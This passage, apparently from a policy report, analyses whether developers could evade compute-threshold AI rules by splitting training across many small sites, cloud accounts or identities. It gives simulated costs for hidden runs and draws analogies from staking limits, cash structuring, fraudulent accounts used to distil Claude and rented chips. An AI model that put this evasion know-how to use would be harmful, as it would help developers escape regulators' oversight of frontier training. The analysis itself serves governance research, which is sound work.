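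The finished model performed about as well as older models trained on single clusters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 82.9% and 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.75 times as much compute, but developers have found better data and training methods since its release in 2023. The comparison therefore cannot show how much separating the machines reduced training efficiency.

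Other training runs over the internet have produced weaker models. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, against 41.7% for LLaMA-2-7B, which used about 40% more compute. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, scored 24.2% after 1.2 trillion tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Here too, differences in data and training recipes could account for much of the gap.

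In all these runs, each participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Avraham and colleagues avoided this by dividing the model's layers into seven stages, so that each machine held only one. They also compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Their run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model had 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. It learned almost as well as a version trained in the ordinary way.

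Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a centralised run on H100s. This figure and Covenant's 94.5% measure how well a run uses its chips, while e measures how much the model gains from each completed FLOP. A developer who rents chips by the hour pays for both kinds of loss. If e is 0.9 and the chips process 63% as much as they would in one cluster, training an equally good model takes about 1.76 times as many chip-hours.

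### Covenant-72B as a compute pool

Covenant-72B was also a working example of pooling. Anyone with suitable hardware could join by registering an identity on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants supply computing power for AI projects. Those who joined uploaded their compressed changes to online storage, where a program called a validator could inspect them. Gauntlet, the scheme for checking and rewarding this work, did not require the organisers to approve participants in advance.

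The validator tested some of the updates in each round by applying them to the model and measuring whether its predictions improved. It also assigned each participant a portion of the training data. If an update helped more on other data than on the assigned portion, the participant received a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work or submitted the same work twice. The validator ran simpler checks on every participant and kept a ranking over time so that one lucky round had little effect. The system also scaled updates to a similar size so that no single participant could dominate the result.

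Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round. On average, 24.4 submitted work and the validator accepted 16.9. The rewards attracted slightly more participants than the run needed, so others could quickly replace anyone who left.

Gauntlet deals with false identities much as Douceur's puzzles do. It makes each identity do useful work rather than trying to find out who is behind it. Someone with 80 suitable chips could register ten identities and fill half the places in a round, but would have to supply as much computing as ten separate owners. Gauntlet checks only a sample of the work, so some copied updates might pass.

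Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities whose work went into the model. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

A regulator would still have had someone to hold responsible. Lidin and colleagues chose the model and data, and adjusted the training schedule when participation fell and again when progress stalled. Pluralis-8B likewise had a central service that admitted machines and assigned them to stages. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, wrote that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were working towards it.

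### How far internet runs are from the thresholds

The table compares the runs described above, using the estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

| Run | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
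| Covenant-72B | Open to anyone; average of 16.9 contributors per round | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | Open to anyone; 330 machines in total | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the European threshold and 208 times as much to reach California's. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, which is roughly a thousand times Covenant's total. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the gap is now closer to ten thousandfold.

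Internet runs had been growing much faster. Epoch AI found that their compute increased 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about twentyfold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to do so before 2030. The two runs published in 2026 do not continue the trend. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest runs in December 2025, and Pluralis-8B is smaller.

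The main constraint so far has been the number of chips. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and round times imply about 81 days of training with an average of some 135 chips. At that pace, 10^25 FLOP would take 4.6 years and 10^26 would take 46 years. A much larger pool is conceivable. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak, and Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulations and AI training are very different workloads, so the raw speeds are not directly comparable. Simulations are needed to test whether the training methods would still work well with so many sites.

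### A company's own data centres

A company that links its own data centres can train a model across them much more easily than strangers on the internet can train one together. It can choose matching chips, keep them running and install dedicated fibre between the sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for community projects without a central coordinator, though other writers use the terms differently. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, though the companies have not disclosed the distances between them. Nvidia has also tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

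With enough fibre, the company may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical run at 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 km of cable, that exchange full gradients at every step. Each step takes about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than in a single cluster. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Because the copies never drift apart, e stays at 1 and the only loss is waiting time. The earlier example of two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, which together escaped the American cluster rule, assumed no loss from training across two sites. That assumption is fairly realistic for a company that can afford the fibre.

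Companies have reasons other than regulation to divide training. Epoch AI emphasises that it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place, and Decoupled DiLoCo was designed to limit the disruption from chip failures. In a simulation of the failures expected with 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that continued without its failed machines.

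None of these experiments tested whether a developer could avoid a legal limit. The internet projects recruited participants openly and published their results, while the large companies used sites they already controlled. A developer who wanted to hide a run would have to find machines and staff without attracting attention, and the experiments did not measure what that would cost.

Many ways of splitting a run do not depend on these methods. Several accounts in the same data centre can use ordinary data-parallel training if the provider lets their machines communicate over its fast internal network. Sequential splitting needs even less communication. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Covenant-72B is about 145 gigabytes and would take 39 minutes to send over a 500-megabit connection. Including the optimiser's saved state could make the transfer several times larger, but the developer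 would need only one transfer per handover.

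## Simulated costs of staying under cluster limits

Rahman estimated the cost of a hidden run with a simulator that extrapolates efficiency losses from published experiments to larger models and many more sites. The simulated developer exceeds every existing training threshold without owning any cluster large enough to require registration. But at the European and Californian thresholds, the resulting models are no better than models a developer could train openly with less compute.

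### The scenario

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also wrote the draft treaty. The simulated developer owns its chips and spreads them over sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, the size above which the treaty would require registration. The sites communicate over 100-megabit-per-second internet connections with a 100-millisecond delay. The authorities search for illicit training by monitoring internet traffic, power and water use, studying satellite and heat images, and inspecting suspicious buildings.

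The run may last up to 740 days, the limit that Rahman's formula gives under a strict treaty. Rahman counts only pre-training, considering it the hardest phase to spread over many sites, and looks for the cheapest hardware that would reach each compute target in time.

### From FLOP performed to model quality

The simulator discounts the FLOP that the chips perform in two stages:

C_local = C_nominal × η

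C_quality = C_local × χ

Local-equivalent compute, C_local, is what a single cluster would need to get the same result from a model of the same size. The efficiency η is a product of up to four factors:

- Synchronisation: sites drift apart when they train for H steps between exchanges. The factor is 1 − α·log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps give a factor of about 0.91.
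- Compression: sending shortened updates loses some information. Rahman uses 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- Replica divergence: averaging the work of many copies of the model (replicas) is less effective than training one copy. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually causes the largest loss.
- Activation compression: this applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to send each other the intermediate results of its layers.

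The other discount, χ, comes from limited memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough in the simulator to train a model of about 91 billion parameters. Sixteen of Nvidia's GH200s, which have more memory, can hold 160 billion. A developer with enough compute for a much larger model must either split the model across sites or train a small one on a lot of data. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022, training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that, a model keeps improving, but more slowly than a larger model would with the same compute. C_quality is the compute that a single cluster would need to train an equally good model of the ideal size.

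For the target of 10^25 FLOP, 34 sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying this by η (0.37) gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, and multiplying that by χ (0.625) gives 6.4 × 10^24. The table shows this result and four others. The nominal figures are local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target, in local-equivalent FLOP | Sites | Nominal FLOP | η | χ | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
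|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

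The costs are about twice the price of the chips, to allow for servers and networking. They leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

Rahman estimates that training at 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much on scattered sites as in one place. This ratio can be checked against a single cluster of about 200 H100s, which at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in 740 days and cost about $10 million. The same calculation for 10^26 FLOP gives 2,000 chips and $100 million, so the scattered version costs 38 times as much at that scale.

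The jump seems to come from the network. At 10^26, pairs of sites share each copy of the model and synchronise after every three steps, which keeps η fairly high but requires a lot of traffic. The roughly 75,000 chips perform only about 7% of the FLOP they could perform in 740 days at 40% utilisation. They probably spend most of the remaining time waiting for data.

### Faster and slower connections

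Rahman repeated the search for 10^25 FLOP with other connection speeds.

| Connection | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | $19 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
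| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |

Very slow connections make the run extremely expensive, but ordinary ones are fast enough. At the average American upload speed of 57 megabits per second, the run costs the same as at 100. At the Chinese average of 47, the cost rises only to $34 million. Latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

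Faster connections make the run cheaper without making the model better. At 300 megabits per second, the cheapest option uses H100s, whose smaller memory limits the model to 91 billion parameters. Quality-adjusted compute stays below 10^25 at every speed Rahman tried.

### What the developer gains

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the European rules with $31 million of hardware and the Californian rules with $3.8 billion. But both laws count compute by model, so using small sites would only make a breach harder to notice. The breach would be large, with nominal compute about 2.7 times the European threshold and 2.5 times the Californian one.

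A developer who is free to use a normal cluster would also gain nothing from hiding its training through either arrangement. The 34 sites produce a model as good as one from a well-planned central run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. About 127 H100s in one cluster could train that model for $6.4 million, and the developer would not have to notify the Commission. For California, the equivalent central run is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold, and would need some $21 million of hardware instead of $3.8 billion.

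In the table, quality-adjusted compute first exceeds 10^25 with 625 sites and $441 million of hardware. Rahman minimised the cost of reaching each compute target, not each level of quality, so a cheaper arrangement might exist. It would have to cost several hundred times less to compete with The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for compliance.

Allowing 740 days also makes little sense under today's laws, which do not slow the rest of the industry. At recent rates of progress, the formula allows four and a half months. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, the developer would need at least 180 sites and $166 million of hardware, and probably more, since efficiency falls as sites are added.

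The draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP changes the comparison, because a developer could no longer build a better model by using an ordinary cluster. With 34 hidden sites, it could train a model equivalent to 6.4 times the legal limit, and with 625 sites, 12 times. These are real gains, and $31 million is not much for a large company or a state.

Two sites gain much less, exceeding the limit by only 30% after two years of training. Rahman assumes that software efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP started near the end of those two years would therefore match a run of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP using today's methods, and could produce a better model than the two sites. Seven sites, with $6.3 million of hardware and quality-adjusted compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would stay ahead of the legal run.

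The treaty counts networked chips as one cluster, so small sites would not be a legal loophole even then. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they would offer deniability, because the owner of a site found by inspectors could claim that it had nothing to do with any larger operation. The post considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's later results involve far fewer sites, which considerably weakens that argument for runs just above 10^24 FLOP.

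### Is the quality measure too harsh?

Rahman argues that χ is too pessimistic for moderately overtrained models. Over its lifetime, a model typically uses about as much compute answering users as it took to train, within a factor of ten. Smaller models take less compute to run, so developers train them on more data than is Chinchilla-optimal. If a hidden run produces a small, heavily trained model, that may be what the developer would have chosen anyway.

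Actual models support this up to a point. The simulated run at 10^25 FLOP uses about 180 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists 214 for Llama 3-70B, 235 for Mistral Large 2 and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. The practice has also become more common: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. (Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. Some models have many more in total, and all of them take up memory.)

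At 10^26, the simulated ratio is about 1,300 tokens per parameter, far above any of these. That run would use about 235 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for the Qwen2.5 models. Rahman acknowledges assuming that the developer has enough good data and never needs to repeat it. If the developer did have to repeat data, the model would be worse than even the quality-adjusted figure indicates.

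The claim about evasion would still fail without χ. The 34 sites would then match a central run of 10^25 FLOP, and the 4,706 sites one of 10^26, but a developer could get practically the same model by training just below either threshold in a single cluster. A hidden run has to go well past the threshold to be useful. On this more generous measure, the 101 sites would match a run of about twice the European threshold, for $91 million.

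The choice of measure matters more for Rahman's statement that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Without χ, the largest simulated run exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, but with χ it only equals the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer training methods would still produce a better model than GPT-4 with the same compute.

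### How far the simulator extrapolates

The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest real run available for comparison, averaged only 17 contributors per round.

Much of the evidence on replicas comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with as many as eight replicas, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four replicas. With eight replicas, loss (prediction error) was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Rahman relies on this trend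 when assuming that the replica penalty shrinks as models grow.

The trend is less clear in the largest models. With four replicas, the penalty was 0.18% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. This small increase may be due to noise or slightly wrong settings, but the results don't show that the penalty keeps falling up to 250 billion parameters.

Small gaps in loss can represent a lot of compute. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. If the amount of data grows with N, compute grows with N², so loss falls roughly as C^−0.048. Making up a gap of 1.1% then takes

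1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.26

times as much compute. Epoch AI, which puts the penalty for eight sites at 1.5, extends the same pattern to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about six. For 34 sites the pattern gives a factor of two, while Rahman's η of 0.37 implies 2.7. Rahman is therefore the more pessimistic of the two, partly because η also includes losses from compression and infrequent synchronisation.

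Experiments from the second half of 2026 tested more replicas, though on tiny models. In *LACCO* (2026), the loss of a 134-million-parameter model rose by 7% when the number of DiLoCo replicas went from 2 to 16. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) used up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. DiLoCo's loss was as much as 16.5% higher than with ordinary training, and a better way of combining the updates reduced the gap to 9.7%. By the conversion above, gaps of 16.5% and 9.7% correspond to roughly 24 and 7 times as much compute.

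Penalties that large would ruin most of Rahman's configurations, but the models he simulated are about a thousand times bigger than the ones tested. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests with 8 to 96 replicas, the gap narrowed as models and datasets grew. Changing the inner optimiser, the rule each site uses for its own training steps, also reduced it. Nobody seems to have tested hundreds of replicas on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the true cost of the larger configurations could be well above or below Rahman's figures.

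Rahman says that most of the extrapolations are cautious and that the basic finding, that scattered sites can pass the thresholds, is robust. The exact figures are much less certain above 10^26 FLOP. The results for sharing a model among sites are especially sensitive to the assumptions. With conservative values and eight sites per copy, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%.

Some assumptions favour the developer. One is that all sites finish each round at the same time, whereas real machines fail and fall behind. In six months, the 34 sites would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 local-equivalent FLOP, which is above the treaty's limit but a quarter of the European threshold. Rahman therefore cannot be right that all the configurations would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins if the developer stopped after six months.

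### Large data centres and rented chips

Splitting a run among large, well-connected sites is far cheaper. In Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked data centres, the network adds less than 1% to construction costs. Even the smallest site has about 110,000 chips, and adjacent sites exchange data at 6 petabits per second, 60 million times the speed of the connections in Rahman's scenario. Together, the sites draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training.

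Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because extra sites require more permits and engineering and add points of failure. But a company could stay under a cluster limit of tens of thousands of chips, like the one in Executive Order 14110, at little extra cost. Splitting becomes expensive only if the limit is very low or counts linked sites as one cluster. The draft treaty's limit does both. It defines machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second as a single cluster, so Epoch AI's network would have to be registered as a whole.

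Other assessments differ mainly in what they expect governments to be able to track. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (March 2025) argued that governments should still be able to see who is training frontier models. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the costs in Rahman's study "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for anyone with a strong reason to build frontier AI. The simulation gives some support to the more relaxed view of the frontier, since a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs billions of dollars. It offers much less reassurance about a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is so far below the frontier that a few million dollars is enough to exceed it.

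Rahman's prices are for purchased hardware, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of splitting a run among rented accounts. A customer with several accounts in one data centre could avoid most of the efficiency loss. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 8-bit precision would cost about $7 million, whereas renting 544 chips spread across 34 sites for 740 days would cost about $19 million. The customer would still have to pass each provider's identity checks. An owner avoids those checks but has to buy hundreds or thousands of chips without the purchases being traced.

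## How people behave under per-identity limits

Banks, online services and blockchain networks have all set limits on each account or identity, and many people have responded by opening more accounts. None of these cases matches a compute threshold exactly, because most of the resources they limit are much easier to divide than a training run. But they provide some evidence about assumptions in the cost comparison, such as the price of an extra account and how much people must gain before they split.

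### Ethereum's limit of 32 ETH

Until May 2025, an Ethereum validator earned rewards on at most 32 ETH, which was also the minimum needed to run one. Someone with 3,200 ETH therefore had to run 100 validators to earn rewards on all of it.

*EIP-7251*, the Ethereum proposal that raised the limit, traces it to an earlier network design in which small groups of validators each needed an honest majority. Keeping validators about equal in size reduced the risk that a single large one would have too much influence. The limit did not stop one owner from running many validators. By October 2023 the network had more than 830,000, and the proposal calls many of them "redundant" because they shared an owner and possibly a computer.

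Extra validators cost large holders very little. In *Increase the MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, a participant from a large staking firm described keeping 1,000 validator keys, worth 32,000 ETH, in each computing environment to limit the damage from a failure. The participant said the number of keys did not affect the firm's overhead "even a little bit". This would make k, the cost of each account in the earlier comparison, almost zero. However, every validator added messages, signatures and memory use for the network as a whole.

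The Pectra upgrade in May 2025 raised the limit to 2,048 ETH per validator and kept the minimum at 32, so owners could merge up to 64 full validators into one. *When Staking Rewards Compound* (Benseddik, Kraner and Tessone, 2026) reports that on 7 April 2026, validators of the new type made up 1.3% of the total (11,575 of 922,721) but held 9.67 million ETH, a quarter of all staked ETH.

Most of that, 7.76 million ETH, came from new deposits rather than merging. Only 1.91 million ETH, about 5% of all stake, came from older validators, whose owners merged 53,561 validators into 2,150 and converted another 6,165 without merging them. Roughly half of all the requests came in a single month near the end of the period.

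Large holders had little reason to merge quickly, since doing so does not change their expected share of blocks. The main financial advantage of the new type is that it reinvests some rewards automatically. In simulations by Benseddik and colleagues, this raised those rewards by 4.7% for holders of up to 2,048 ETH, but by only 0.3% for holders of 8,192 to 10,240 ETH. For these larger holders, the gain was about 0.6 ETH a year, or about $1,200 at the July 2026 price.

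Owners who merge validators must pay a fee and wait in a queue to withdraw rewards that the old type pays out automatically. EIP-7251 also raises the concern that large validators would risk more from a penalty proportional to their balance, and considers reducing the penalty to encourage merging.

In July 2026, the staking service Lido began a much larger consolidation, which it said would merge more than 265,000 validators (Lido, 2026). That is close to the 300,000 in the example Maleki and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem. Lido projected that the network's total would fall from about 880,000 validators to 628,000, and that the new type's share of stake would rise from 32% to 52%. Its main stated reasons were to reduce the load on the network and follow Ethereum's development plans. The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026) reports that Lido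 expected the move to take up to six months and cost about 738.5 ETH in missed rewards. Lido also described the work as technically complex and operationally costly.

Ethereum's limit is probably the clearest example of one that increased the number of accounts without restraining their owners. It resembles a compute threshold applied separately to each account, except that Ethereum's rules openly allowed splitting, and splitting caused no loss of efficiency. Owners were slow to merge their accounts afterwards, which suggests that a large number of accounts is weak evidence of evasion. They may keep accounts separate because merging is a nuisance or because separation protects them from failures.

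Ethereum also shows how hard it is to trace accounts to their owners. Its public ledger lists every validator but not who operates it, so Benseddik and colleagues relied on labels maintained by the community. The labels linked about 80% of the old-type validators in their comparison to known staking providers. The researchers counted the rest as run by solo stakers, although some probably belonged to professional operators whom nobody had labelled yet.

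### Cardano's pledge

Cardano, another proof-of-stake network, tried to make splitting less attractive. Owners of its currency, ada, delegate it to stake pools, whose operators run the network. A pool's rewards stop growing once it holds 1/k of the ada in circulation, and the network set k at 500 in December 2020. An operator whose pool has reached this limit can open another, and some operators, including large exchanges, have run many.

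The intended deterrent is the pledge, an amount of the operator's own ada committed to a pool. For a full pool, the reward is proportional to

1 + a × p

where p is the pledge as a share of the pool's stake and a is a parameter that Cardano launched at 0.3. A full pool consisting entirely of its operator's own ada earns 30% more than a full pool with no pledge, but a pledge of 1% adds only 0.3%.

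An operator with enough ada to pledge 1% of one full pool could spread it over ten full pools instead. The bonus would fall to 0.03% in each pool, but the total would stay the same, so the operator would lose nothing directly and could collect fees from all ten. Each pool would be less attractive to delegators, but if they earn 3% a year, the difference is less than 0.01 percentage points, which few would notice. A compute rule that required a deposit for each account would have the same weakness if the deposit was small compared with the value of the run.

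### The $10,000 rule for cash

Bank reporting in the United States is the closest legal counterpart to a compute threshold. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and they must add up a day's transactions if they know the same person made or benefited from them. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, it must report a $12,000 deposit. If the customer uses two different banks, neither has to file this report.

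Congress dealt with this by making it a crime to arrange transactions to evade the report, which is known as structuring. The ban, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, applies even if each deposit is below $10,000 and the money is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to evade the report.

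It is hard to estimate how often people structure deposits because successful attempts go undetected. In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a sample of Internal Revenue Service structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. That figure partly reflects which cases investigators chose to pursue, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of all structuring that involves legal money.

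Still, some people with legal income split deposits, even though the bank files the report and being reported is almost no burden to them. Some may have misunderstood the rule or wanted to avoid attention, and others may have had innocent reasons for making small deposits. In the earlier cost comparison, a developer complies if the paperwork costs less than splitting, but people who dislike scrutiny for its own sake might split even when the paperwork is free. AI developers have lawyers and far more at stake, but they too might split to avoid a regulator's attention.

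A developer who uses two cloud companies is much like a depositor who uses two banks, except that separate deposits need no further coordination. The American proposal on cloud customers contained no equivalent of section 5324. The European and Californian laws don't need one to establish a duty, but a structuring offence could still help prosecutors there charge people who knowingly help a developer hide the total.

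### Free cloud accounts

Cloud companies often give each new customer a small allowance of free computing, which is a per-identity limit with no legal duty attached. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a January 2023 report by a security company's research team, describes a group that used these allowances to mine cryptocurrency. The group created more than 130,000 accounts on several services, including 100,723 on the hosting platform Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, it opened three to five accounts a minute on the software platform GitHub.

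The group also left bills unpaid. One of the largest unpaid bills Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspected others were much larger. Providers can respond by withdrawing the allowance. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing the effort of managing fraud and abuse.

Here the group split computing power itself across accounts, but the example is weak evidence about large training runs because mining programs can work independently on slow machines. If each of the 130,000 accounts had run continuously at 10^11 FLOP per second, a plausible speed for a few ordinary processor cores, the group would have needed about 24 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

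A developer who splits a frontier run needs only a few accounts, but each must be very large. In the earlier example, four accounts shared a run costing $500 million, or $125 million each. A provider would not sell that much capacity through an automated sign-up form. It would probably negotiate a contract and check whether the customer could pay. The ease of opening free accounts is therefore a poor guide to k for large training runs.

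### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest recent cases involve access to AI models. Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around this restriction to train their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. In one case, a reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

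The activity continued after the disclosure. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a campaign, linked to Alibaba, that used more than 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five.

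| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in a network used over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day campaign |
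| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The periods differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't easily check this because the records are private. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

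Bans on individual accounts had limited effect. When Anthropic banned the group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together. In effect, this replaces a limit on each account with a limit on each actor, which depends on Anthropic attributing the accounts correctly.

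Some developers obtained Claude's answers through other companies. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models without disclosing its owner. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges from data vendors, so it needed no accounts of its own for that material.

Uren attributes the scale to a grey market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists in China. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and sometimes recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Resellers undercut official prices by as much as 70–90%, partly by using free credits and selling customers' records. A developer who wants thousands of accounts can therefore buy access from an existing business, and ordinary users help pay for the infrastructure. Uren expects government action against this market to have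 little effect. He thinks measures against particular companies are more promising but doubts that the United States would risk damaging its relations with China.

As with split training, using many accounts concealed how much of the service one organisation was using. The developers could not lawfully buy the service, so their incentive was closer to that created by a cap than by a reporting threshold. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer gains far more by evading a prohibition than by avoiding paperwork.

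However, reselling access to Claude is technically much easier than splitting a training run. Each request to Claude is small and independent of the others, so a reseller can spread millions of them over thousands of accounts without losing efficiency. If one account is banned, another can take over immediately. If a training run is split evenly across four accounts and one is banned, the run loses a quarter of its capacity and the developer has to find another large cluster.

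### Renting what one cannot buy

Rented capacity can also defeat limits that depend on ownership. Proof-of-work relies on attackers having to acquire a great deal of mining power, but on a small network, renting it for a few hours may be enough. In summer 2020, an attacker rewrote part of the transaction history of Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, and spent the same coins twice. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker paid about $192,000 to rent mining power and made about $5.6 million.

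One buyer could have carried out this attack under a single name, so it did not exploit a per-identity limit. Miners join Bitcoin's mining pools mainly for a steadier income, not in response to such a limit. The attack does resemble AI training in that the attacker needed the hardware only briefly. A developer needs a cluster for only a few months, so a register of chip owners would have to cover rentals too in order to identify who used the chips.

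Chinese AI companies have used rented chips in a similar way under American export controls. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. Nvidia could not lawfully sell those chips to China, but an Indonesian telecommunications company could buy the servers and rent them out. If each chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the installation could perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly eight weeks at 40% utilisation.

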